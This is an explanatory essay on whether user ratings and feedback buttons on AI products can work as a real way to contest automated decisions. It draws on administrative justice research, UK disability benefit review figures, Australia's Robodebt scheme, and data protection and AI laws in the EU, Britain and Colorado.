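# Can user ratings and feedback buttons function as a real way to contest AI decisions?

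## What is a feedback button, and what is it to contest a decision?

A feedback button is a one-step control for judging something an AI system has produced. Examples include the thumbs up and thumbs down under a chatbot's answer, stars, "not interested" links and report flags. Pressing one records the person's judgement, which is called a rating. Companies and public bodies collect ratings mainly to measure how well a product performs and to improve it, though they sometimes present the buttons as a way for people to object. To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and seek to change it. People have long contested official decisions through appeals, tribunals and ombudsmen (independent officials who investigate complaints), and the study of how they do so is called administrative justice. Whether pressing a button counts as contesting depends on what the person is rating and what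 anyone is then required to do about it.

### The kinds of button

Most popular AI products now have some kind of feedback button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with features that generate text or images and found feedback tools in 32 of them. The project was a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay, and six of the 32 were eBay's own features. Thumbs up or down was the most common design, and many products followed the vote with a menu of preset reasons, a free-text box, or both. Stars did less well, and one eBay customer who was shown a five-star scale complained of "too many shades of gray".

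Services that recommend things, such as video sites, often have a "not interested" or "show less of this" button. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of its guidebook for designers of AI products, warns that such a button may only filter what appears on the screen without changing the underlying model. The model may also register the wrong preference, such as a liking for one creator when the viewer wants more videos about parenthood.

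Report flags come from social media, where they are often users' only means of asking a platform to act against offensive content, according to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023). The best-known analysis of them is Crawford and Gillespie's *What is a flag for?* (2014). On Vine, a short-video service of the time, a user reported a post with a single click, could not give a reason, and could not withdraw the report. Crawford and Gillespie called this "a technical rendition of 'I object.'" YouTube offered much more, with menus, sub-menus and a 500-character text box. But a longer menu still lists only the objections that the platform's designers thought of. A user who flagged a picture on the photo site Flickr could report that its owner had put it in the wrong category, but could not argue that it should not be on the site at all. Crawford and Gillespie found that all these designs gave users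 little room to express how serious the matter was or to dispute the rule itself.

Free-text boxes help with this to some extent. By 2023, ChatGPT users who clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could also write a comment, tick checkboxes, and compare a regenerated answer with the original. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and then analysed what the interface made easy and hard. They concluded that it encouraged individuals to send simple, frequent, one-way comments on performance, and discouraged discussion among users or any collective input.

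Microsoft's design guidance lists two uses for explicit feedback: evaluating the system, including deciding whether to deploy it, and training it. Google PAIR's list is similar. A product team can read the feedback for themes and change the product, or use the feedback as a signal for the model. Neither list includes reconsidering the particular item the user disliked. Google PAIR does encourage designers to let feedback take effect immediately where possible. For example, a running app might drop hilly routes after a runner objects to one. This changes the next recommendation without anyone having to ask whether the last one was a mistake.

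Microsoft also lists as a benefit that feedback "gives the user a voice". That description is generous, since the same guidance lists as a common pitfall that users cannot tell which item their feedback is about. Frik and colleagues found this confusion when they tested a prototype with 13 eBay buyers and sellers, who disagreed over whether the thumbs referred to the text just generated or to the whole feature. Some of those asked to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, at first skipped the thumbs and looked for a report option or customer support. Thirteen people and an imagined problem are weak evidence, but the result suggests that some users already see the thumbs as a vote and expect to raise serious objections elsewhere.

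### Outputs and decisions about people

The phrase "AI decision" covers two things, and much of the confusion about feedback buttons comes from treating them as the same. One is an output shown to a user, such as a chatbot's answer or a recommended film. The other is a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a benefit, a loan or a job, whether an insurer pays her claim, or whether a platform closes her account. A user who dislikes an output can ignore it or ask again, but a decision about a person, such as a loan refusal, still affects her if she ignores it.

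A rating can come close to remedying a bad output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, mention earlier research on systems in which users overrode low-impact decisions, such as recommendations, by adjusting a rating. With film recommendations, this works because the system that records the dislike also picks the next film, and because the last recommendation has no other consequences. Most decisions about people meet neither condition.

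The British government's chatbot for official guidance shows that an agency can clearly separate a chatbot's output from a decision about a person. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the public record for the tool, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. The entry under "Appeals and review" reads: "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." The chatbot summarises guidance and links to the original pages. Its users' opinions still matter to the people who build it, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a progress report from the Government Digital Service (GDS), includes the figure that nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful. Those opinions are about the chatbot and don't affect anyone's benefit claim. Output and decision are harder to separate once an agency uses a chatbot to pass on decisions made elsewhere, because the person reading the answer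 then sees both on the same screen.

Also, the person who can press the button is often not the person affected by the decision. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes decision makers, who work alongside an AI system, from decision subjects, the people the decision concerns. It gives doctors and their patients as one example.

 

According to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, recruiters who use LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, an AI agent that searches for job candidates, can give feedback on the candidates as they go, and the agent adapts to each recruiter's preferences. The candidates are the decision subjects, but the feedback comes from the recruiters.

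Public benefits can work in the same way. Caseworkers use a tool called Avola to help assess eligibility, but according to the official register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a staff member at a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and a caseworker who departs from Avola's recommendation may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If Avola had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the caseworker would press them, not the citizen. The paper's hazard analysis includes the risk that a citizen cannot contest Avola through the complaints procedure. This is not a documented case, but it could plausibly happen to someone who never sees the tool.

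### Complaint, appeal, redress and recourse

Feedback ordinarily means information about how a product or service performed, and nobody is obliged to reply to it. A complaint expresses dissatisfaction and asks for a response, though not necessarily for a different decision. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, which is guidance for English councils, defines a complaint as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made", about a service, an action or a failure to act. The person need not use the word "complaint". Under that definition, a thumbs-down could plausibly count as a complaint.

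The rules for English social housing support the opposite view. Since April 2024, landlords have been legally required to follow the Housing Ombudsman's complaints code. Under clause 1.6, reproduced in one landlord's *Complaints Self Assessment Form* (2025), dissatisfaction that a resident expresses in a survey does not count as a complaint. The landlord should, wherever possible, tell the resident how to pursue one, and a landlord that asks for wider feedback must include details of how to complain. The clause does not mention buttons, but by analogy a thumbs-down would seem not to count as a complaint either, and the agency that collected it would have to tell the person how to make a formal one.

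An appeal is a request for someone with the power to change a decision to look at it again. *Citizen Redress* (Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues, 2005), a study for the auditor of British central government, describes how officials sort expressions of dissatisfaction into complaints and appeals. Complaints concern how a case was handled, such as delay or neglect, while appeals concern whether the decision was correct. A person who appeals may first ask the body to reconsider its own decision, which is called internal review, and may then go to a tribunal, an independent panel or judge whose ruling binds the department. Appellants often supply new evidence along the way. The researchers thought most appeals should fail if the administration is well run, so contesting a decision means having it reconsidered by someone who can change it, whether or not they do.

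Whether an objection is treated as a complaint or an appeal matters a good deal to the person making it. Under the policy in Slough Borough Council's *Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman self-assessment against requirements of Code 2025*, the complaints procedure does not cover services that have their own statutory appeal. Someone who complains about a refusal from one of those services, when she should have appealed, has used the wrong procedure. Dunleavy and colleagues thought this division awkward for citizens, and that a single idea of "getting things put right" would serve them better. This favours buttons, or at least something as simple as a button, since people should not need to know the categories before they object, though somebody must then sort the objections for them.

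Redress is what puts a wrong right, whether a changed decision, compensation, a correction or an apology. Dunleavy and colleagues use "citizen redress" more broadly, to cover the routes to a remedy as well as the results. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that many submitters thought a right to contest was not enough without redress.

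In the computer science literature, recourse means what a person could change about her own situation to get a better decision next time, assuming the present decision is correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. They argue that recourse concerns a future decision, whereas contesting concerns a past one. If an applicant learns that she would have got the interview if she were white, she has strong grounds to contest the decision, but the information is useless for recourse because she cannot act on it.

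Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Triggering a review requires showing only a serious possibility of error. A bare thumbs-down does not meet even this lower standard, because it is evidence only of displeasure. An agency could choose to open a review whenever someone pressed the button, but the reason for the review would then be the agency's own rule.

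### A refusal of housing benefit

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. A woman applies to a public agency for housing benefit, a payment towards her rent. The agency uses an automated system to decide claims. Her employer recently paid her several months of back pay in one sum, which the system treats as her normal monthly income. This puts her over the limit, so the agency refuses her claim. She asks the agency's chatbot what happened, and it answers that her claim was unsuccessful because her income is too high. Below the answer are thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and she presses thumbs-down.

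The agency learns from this that a user disliked an answer. She may have meant that the refusal was wrong, but another claimant might press the same button because the wording was cold, because she thinks the income limit is unfair, or because she wanted to speak to a person. The chatbot's answer is also accurate, since the agency did refuse the user's claim for the reason given. A member of staff who checked the answer could properly mark it as good and move on.

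Who receives the rating matters as much as its content. At GOV.UK Chat, the AI team members who monitor the chatbot's responses can access the stored questions and answers. If the invented agency has a similar arrangement, her thumbs-down goes to people who can improve the chatbot but have no power over her claim.

The rating also leaves out her reason for objecting. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally describes where errors can enter a decision of this general kind. Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender cannot observe this, so it should approve the loan if the probability of repayment given her true circumstances, p(x), is above some threshold τ. In practice, the lender has only a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and the circumstances on file, x̃, so it approves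 the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ. The decision may be wrong because the file is wrong (x̃ differs from x) or because the model is wrong (p̂ differs from p). Even a perfect estimate can lead to the wrong decision if x omits a fact that would have shown whether she would repay.

Each kind of error needs different evidence. Correct records can show that the file is wrong, an omitted fact can override the prediction, and an equally well-supported model that gives the opposite answer may cast doubt on the model. The woman's problem still counts as a bad file even if the housing-benefit system applies a fixed income rule and predicts nothing, and her payslips would prove the error. Her thumbs-down does not identify the error, include the payslips, or convey that she wants a new decision with payment from the date she first qualified. Recourse would not help her either, because it would amount to advice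 to reapply once her monthly income is below the limit, and it already is.

A free-text box could fix part of this. She could type that the money was back pay, give her claim number and ask for a new decision, and her message would then contain nearly everything an appeal does. It would still need to reach someone with the power to change the decision and a duty to consider doing so.

Three things might follow from her rating. It might change her own decision, if it leads someone to reopen the claim. It might change later decisions but not hers, if the agency notices a cluster of bad ratings, discovers that its system misreads back pay, and fixes the error. Or it might change no decisions, and at most lead the agency to word its refusals more kindly. The question is which of these a feedback button can bring about, and under what conditions.

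## What makes a way of challenging decisions effective?

Lawyers who work on administrative justice study the rules that make a challenge fair, while social scientists study who brings challenges and what happens to them. They have no agreed checklist, but eight features recur in inquiries, judgments and research: notice of the decision, usable reasons, an accessible channel, an independent reviewer, access to the record, a deadline, power to change the outcome, and a way to apply lessons to later decisions. Each can serve as a test of a feedback button.

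Several of these appear in a list that Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019) drew from Australian administrative law for people who design ways to challenge algorithmic decisions. They compiled it informally from the lead author's legal training and work in government agencies, so it has only the authority of an experienced practitioner. Their paper, *Designing for Contestation*, also distinguishes the aim of having expert users explore a system and give feedback to improve its decisions from the aim of letting the people affected appeal. When LinkedIn's recruiters rate candidates for an AI agent, they serve the first aim, but their ratings don't give candidates a way to appeal.

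### The eight tests

People can challenge a decision only if they know about it, and someone has to tell them that they can. Lyons and colleagues explain that in Australia, notice of a decision comes with information about how to start a review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into an unlawful system for recovering welfare debts, recommended that departments state on their websites that they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works, and give the people affected a clear path to review. The woman in the invented housing benefit case learned why the agency had refused her only because she asked a chatbot, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answer gave no information about appeals.

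She also needs reasons that she can use. *TS v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a British benefits judgment, deals with claimants who lose an award although they say their condition is the same or worse. According to the judgment, refusing them without understandable reasons "is bound to lead to a feeling of injustice". Reasons also show a person which evidence to bring. An Australian statement of reasons should set out the findings of fact, the material behind them and the reasoning. "Your income is too high" is a reason, but it omits the month and the payment that produced the figure, the details that would prompt her to look for her payslips.

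People must be able to find the channel and afford to use it. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, most of whom used platforms that offered some way to appeal the removal of a post. Of these users, 245 had not appealed, and some of them said they did not know how or expected no reply. Fees can also be an obstacle. Australia's general tribunal for reviewing government decisions hears most welfare cases free, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) lists application fees of A$1,121 to A$3,496 in some of the tribunal's other divisions.

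An independent reviewer has no stake in the first decision and does not answer to the people who made it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, describes the tribunal as an independent check on the quality of their decisions. For automated decisions, Lyons and colleagues also ask whether a review carried out by an algorithm would simply produce the same result. If the housing benefit system processed the same file again, it would refuse the woman again.

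Access to the record means the person can see the information and the method behind the decision. Lyons and colleagues give the example of teachers in Houston, Texas, whose school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to evaluate them and, in some cases, end their contracts. The private company that designed EVAAS treated the model's source code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the loss of their jobs without this information.

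Delay can make a successful challenge worthless, since back payments do not undo an eviction. Challengers usually face strict time limits. A person refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term disability, normally has one month to ask for an internal review and, if that fails, another month to appeal, according to Maxwell's *PIP Appeal Guide for Arthritis*. The state often takes longer. In October 2026, some 71,000 people were waiting for the result of an internal review of a PIP decision, according to a minister in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Suspending a decision while it is being challenged can reduce the harm of delay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it.

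Someone in the process must have the power to change the outcome, and reviewers differ considerably in how much of this power they have. The Australian tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the official, considers all the evidence, including any the official never had, and makes a new decision. A court usually decides only whether the official acted lawfully, and sends the case back if not. An AI product team that reads feedback has less power over a benefit claim than the tribunal or the court.

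The last test is whether reviewers' findings change later decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia, as saying that review exists both to do justice in individual cases and "to secure an improvement in primary administrative decision-making". The Ombudsman recommends that agencies report to their senior executives every quarter on trends in tribunal decisions, including cases that settle, and set measurable objectives for improvement. Designers of feedback buttons similarly hope that ratings will improve later decisions, and a button is more likely to pass this test than any of the others.

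### What independence adds

British disability benefits have unusually good figures on internal and independent review, because claimants must go through an internal review before they can get an independent one. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carries out the internal review, which the law calls a mandatory reconsideration.

According to the latest figures in DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), 26% of the PIP reconsiderations the department completed in the three months to April 2026 led to a changed award. Tribunals overturned a much higher share, 67%, of the PIP decisions that reached a hearing between April and June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

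These two rates are not a fair comparison of the reviewers, partly because they measure different things. The 26% includes disputes about reviews of existing awards and about claims that the department refused before any assessment, for instance because a form came back late. It also includes any change to an award, and the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* points out that a reconsideration can reduce one. The tribunal's 67% includes only changes in the claimant's favour.

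Selection bias, which arises when the people who take a step differ from those who don't, is a larger problem. Most claimants give up after a failed reconsideration. If those with weak cases are more likely to give up, the tribunal receives a stronger set of cases than the department did, which raises its overturn rate. But the department has already corrected some of the most obvious mistakes, which lowers the rate. The headline rates do not show which effect is larger.

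DWP also publishes figures that follow the same decisions from start to finish, and these are more informative. They cover 3.6 million initial PIP decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Scaled down to 1,000 decisions and rounded, they look like this:

| Stage | Per 1,000 initial decisions |
|---|---|
| Claimant asks for reconsideration | about 200 |
| Department changes the award at reconsideration | about 30 |
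| Claimant lodges an appeal | about 70 |
| Department gives way before the hearing | about 13 |
| Tribunal overturns the decision at a hearing | about 30 |

Internal review and tribunal hearings therefore change roughly the same number of decisions, although the tribunal's higher rate for this group (65%, compared with 16% for internal review) makes it seem about four times as willing to find a mistake.

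The same figures allow a cautious estimate of what internal review misses. Even if every claimant who gave up after reconsideration had no case, claimants won on appeal in about 43 of the roughly 170 decisions the department left standing, or a quarter. The true share is probably a little lower, since some appellants will have won a partial increase at reconsideration and wanted more. Even so, selection cannot explain the result away, because a substantial number of people whom the department had turned down twice got more when they appealed.

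UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, 3%, as a minister's answer to a November 2026 question about what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal overturns. This is accurate and consistent with the table, but it is a share of all initial decisions, including those that gave claimants everything they asked for. Nobody asked for a review of about 80% of initial decisions, so the fact that they stood is weak evidence that they were right.

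The tribunal's recorded reasons for overturning PIP decisions provide some support for the view that its independence makes the difference. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, the most common reason in 2021, 2022 and the first nine months of 2023 was that the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. In 2022 this was the reason in about 16,700 cases, while the claimant's spoken evidence was decisive in 8,800 and only 200 were decided by new written evidence. So in most of these cases the claimant did not win by producing a document the department had lacked.

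However, the pattern was different in 2016, when spoken evidence accounted for about 22,900 overturned decisions and a different view of the same facts for about 7,700, according to a longer series from Parallel Parliament. Either tribunals and claimants changed, the department got better at collecting evidence beforehand, or the way reasons were recorded changed. When a panel reaches a different conclusion on the same facts, that could reflect its expertise or a more generous reading of the rules as much as its independence.

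Better evidence, to my mind an outsider's obvious place to look, lies in the appeals that never reach a hearing.

In 19% of appeals against initial decisions, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour after the claimant appealed but before the hearing. The share was 45% for appeals about reviews of existing awards. The department had refused to make some or all of each change at reconsideration. Some claimants no doubt sent new evidence with their appeals, but the prospect of an outside judge probably also made officials review the cases more carefully.

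A reviewer can achieve a lot without being independent. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Hearing from the person seems to matter at tribunals as well. In Northern Ireland, appellants in 2025/26 succeeded in 58.2% of oral hearings, a higher rate than in cases without one, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*, although people with stronger cases may be readier to attend. Independence probably helps too, but a good part of the tribunal's advantage may come from asking people what happened and listening to the answer. A thumbs-down button gives users neither an independent reviewer nor a chance to explain what happened.

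Independent review is also slow. DWP took a median of 43 days to reconsider decisions on new claims in April 2026, 36 days less than three months earlier. Social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. New appeals had risen by 55% in a year, and about 129,000 were still open at the end of June.

### Robodebt: successful appeals and a scheme that continued

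A tribunal can correct many individual decisions without changing the system that produced them. This happened in Australia under Robodebt, a scheme the government began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits.

The scheme relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated the result as what she had earned in each. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the system would calculate that she had been overpaid. As with the woman who received back pay, the system would have her total income right but its timing wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging,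 as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

People who received these debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could replace the department's decision with its own. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not even respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. But some people appealed and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in a later government, criticising political opponents who had been ministers in the government responsible, told parliament that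 the Royal Commission had counted at least 424 tribunal cases against income averaging.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could have accepted Carney's reasoning and stopped, or appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it did neither. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". First-tier decisions were private and an appeal would have made the cases public, so not appealing also protected the government from bad publicity.

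Part of the explanation is administrative. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling, and that she told the inquiry nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The Royal Commission found that neither department involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, following the legal principles that emerged from them, or bringing significant cases to senior officials.

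*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, recounts that the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts. The Federal Court concluded in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

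The scheme did fairly well on the first seven tests for an appellant who reached the tribunal, where an independent reviewer had the power to cancel her debt. It failed the eighth, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people who never appealed. Correcting a system therefore needs separate arrangements from correcting an individual decision. An individual decision needs a reviewer with power over the case, while a system needs someone with power over it who learns of the problem and has to act on it.

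An agency could also fail in the reverse way, by fixing its software after a cluster of bad ratings but never reopening the claims it had already refused.

Robodebt can be used to argue both for and against feedback buttons. Its appeals branch had little time to read, and a count of bad ratings takes seconds to read. Lyons and colleagues also argue that individual challenges may not reveal faults such as discriminatory bias, and that third-party audits may be better suited to finding them. Ratings might help direct such audits. But the Robodebt departments already had reasoned rulings from an independent tribunal explaining what was wrong, and a legal explanation is much harder to misunderstand than a set of ratings. An organisation that can disregard such rulings could easily disregard ratings too.

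The Royal Commission recommended systems for telling senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, publication of important first-tier rulings, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the recommendations it counted. Progress has been uneven. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions, and none had published one. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another set of welfare debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on its method. An agency may have respectable grounds for thinking a tribunal mistaken, but the Federal Court had already said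 that the agency should then appeal.

### What is redress for?

Whether a lightweight channel is good enough depends partly on what one thinks redress should achieve. Some people value redress because it produces correct outcomes, some because it shows respect for the person, and some because it keeps the administration within the law. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of US disability benefits, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw gave the best-known account of why such views conflict. He described three models of administrative justice, each with its own idea of a good decision.

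In the model Mashaw called bureaucratic rationality, a good decision is an accurate one at a reasonable cost. Officials collect facts and apply the programme's rules, and managers check their work. Someone who holds this view could accept a feedback button even if users got no individual replies, provided the ratings helped managers find errors. He had argued in the 1970s that appeals are a poor way to make a mass system accurate, and that agencies should rely more on systematic quality control. The PIP figures give this argument some support, since a process that examines only the fifth of decisions that claimants dispute cannot do much about mistakes in the rest. But a manager who relies on a button will miss the cases of people who stay silent, which a random sample would include.

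Mashaw's second model, professional treatment, is based on the relationship between doctor and patient. A good decision serves the individual client's needs, and an expert reaches it by getting to know her. Here a thumbs-down could usefully prompt a caseworker to ring and ask what is wrong. Without the call it would achieve very little, because the model depends on one person's judgement about another.

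In Mashaw's moral judgment model, as in a court, the parties dispute what someone deserves, each argues a case, and a neutral person decides between them. A bare rating fails almost completely by this standard because the claimant makes no argument and nobody has to answer one. A button that starts an appeal can meet the standard if a hearing follows.

Respect for the person fits best with the last two models. On this view, people are owed an explanation and a considered answer even if the decision was right. Experiments are needed to show whether they actually feel heard. Control of the administration is a separate aim, concerned with whether the agency obeys the law rather than with the individual. Ratings could contribute to it if outsiders could inspect them and require a response. If only the agency sees them, they offer no more control than the private rulings did in the Robodebt case.

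Michael Adler, a British scholar of social policy, later added to Mashaw's models, including a consumerist one in which public services should respond to their users. Feedback buttons fit this model most naturally. A consumer's dissatisfaction is useful information whether or not she is right, and a business can respond by improving the product for everyone. But a benefit claimant may be legally entitled to money, and improving the service for later claimants does not get her that money.

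### Four channels compared

The table applies the eight tests to a thumbs-down with no text box or follow-up, and to three older channels. The complaint form is the kind an English council uses, and the last two columns follow the arrangements for PIP. "Yes" means the channel normally provides the feature, though it may do so badly in a particular case.

| Test | Bare thumbs-down | Complaint form | Internal review | Independent appeal |
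|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | No | Partly: a reply can direct the person to an appeal | Yes: the decision letter starts the process | Yes: the reconsideration notice starts the process |
| Usable reasons | No | Partly: the reply may explain how staff handled the case | Yes | Yes |
| Accessible channel | Yes for the tool's users; no for people who never see it | Mostly: it takes time and some writing | Partly: free, but with a one-month limit and a risk of a lower award | Partly: free, but long and demanding |
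| Independent reviewer | No: there may be no reviewer | No at first; an ombudsman may look later | No: the same department decides | Yes |
| Access to the record | No | Partly: the person may have to ask separately | Partly: she has the letter, but may lack the full file | Yes: both sides see the papers |
| Deadline | No | Yes, where a complaints code sets one | Partly: firm for the claimant, variable for the department | Partly: firm for the claimant, but hearings are slow |
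| Power to change the outcome | No | Partly: an apology or correction, but rarely a new decision on entitlement | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons for later decisions | Possibly, if someone studies the ratings and can change the system | Possibly, if the council analyses its complaints | Possibly, if reviewers report patterns | Possibly, if the agency heeds the rulings |

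## What do laws on automated decisions require, and would a button satisfy them?

Several laws now give people rights when an automated system decides something important about them. Most don't specify how a person must object, so a single press of a button could start the legal process if its label made the request clear enough. The laws are stricter about what the organisation must do next, and ordinary ratings don't lead to any of those required steps.

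### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

The best known of these rights is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that a system makes about a person without human involvement, with legal or similarly significant effects on that person. An organisation may automate such decisions only if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it probably would for a benefit claim, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

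The organisation responsible for the data must respond within one month, or three if requests are complex or numerous. GDPR prescribes no form for the request. If a button beneath a loan refusal read "Ask a person to look at this decision again", a lender that received the click and knew whose application it concerned could hardly claim that nobody had asked for human intervention. A thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer does not make that request. The loan button would still not let the applicant express her point of view, which Article 22(3) lists as a separate entitlement.

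Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 more useful to the people it protects. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German credit agency calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An applicant can therefore have rights against a company whose software she has never used and which has no interface where it could offer her a feedback button.

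The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It connected this right to Article 22(3), because people cannot properly dispute a result without knowing how the system reached it.

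Article 22's main gap is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Caseworkers who use Avola, the benefits tool described earlier, make the final decision, so the article may not protect the citizens they assess. If caseworkers follow the tool nearly every time, those citizens could cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the article applies.

Britain kept GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate significant decisions on a wider range of grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. The organisation must tell the person about such a decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply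 whether or not a law authorises the decision, so they would normally cover the housing benefit claimant if she lived in Britain and the agency's system had refused her without human involvement.

Since June 2026 the Act has also required organisations to make it easier to complain about their use of personal data, for example by providing an electronic form. They must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and tell the complainant the outcome. A thumbs-down with a text box could plausibly serve as such a form, if the organisation treated the comments as complaints and replied to them.

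### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two rights, but neither entitles a person to a new decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI products. The authority takes complaints into account but does not have to settle the complainant's own case. A person who used a report flag inside a product would not be exercising this right, because the report goes to the company.

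Article 86 covers most of the "high-risk" uses in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if an organisation relied on such a system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline for the answer. She might be able to make this request by clicking a button labelled "Explain this decision", but not by clicking a thumbs-down.

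Articles 85 and 86 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as were the duties on Annex III systems that they partly depend on, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose postponing the two articles, but the delay would still weaken them. It is unclear how a person could demand an explanation of a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply, and an organisation that kept no logs may have little to base an explanation on.

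### Colorado's new law

Colorado has tried to combine explanation, error correction and review in one sequence. The governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and its duties apply from 1 January 2027. The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

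This law can still apply when a human makes the decision, whereas a human decision-maker can take a case outside GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool that guides or assists a decision is covered if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. California's rules start on the same day and cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement. But they generally require a business either to let people opt out of the automated process or to offer an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

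In Colorado, an organisation that uses an automated decision tool and decides against someone has 30 days to describe the decision, the tool's role and their rights in plain language. The person can then ask for the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected, and request "meaningful human review". As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defined this as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output.

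The right is seriously limited, because organisations must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and people cannot sue under the law if an organisation fails to do so. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

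Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August would require a clearly labelled link to a request page that people could use at any hour and in few steps. Someone able to process the requests would have to monitor the page. It would have to let a person explain why she wants a review, identify the information she disputes and supply evidence. A bare thumbs-down would not meet that requirement, but a button that opens such a page could. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and automated decision-making tools could not assist with the review.

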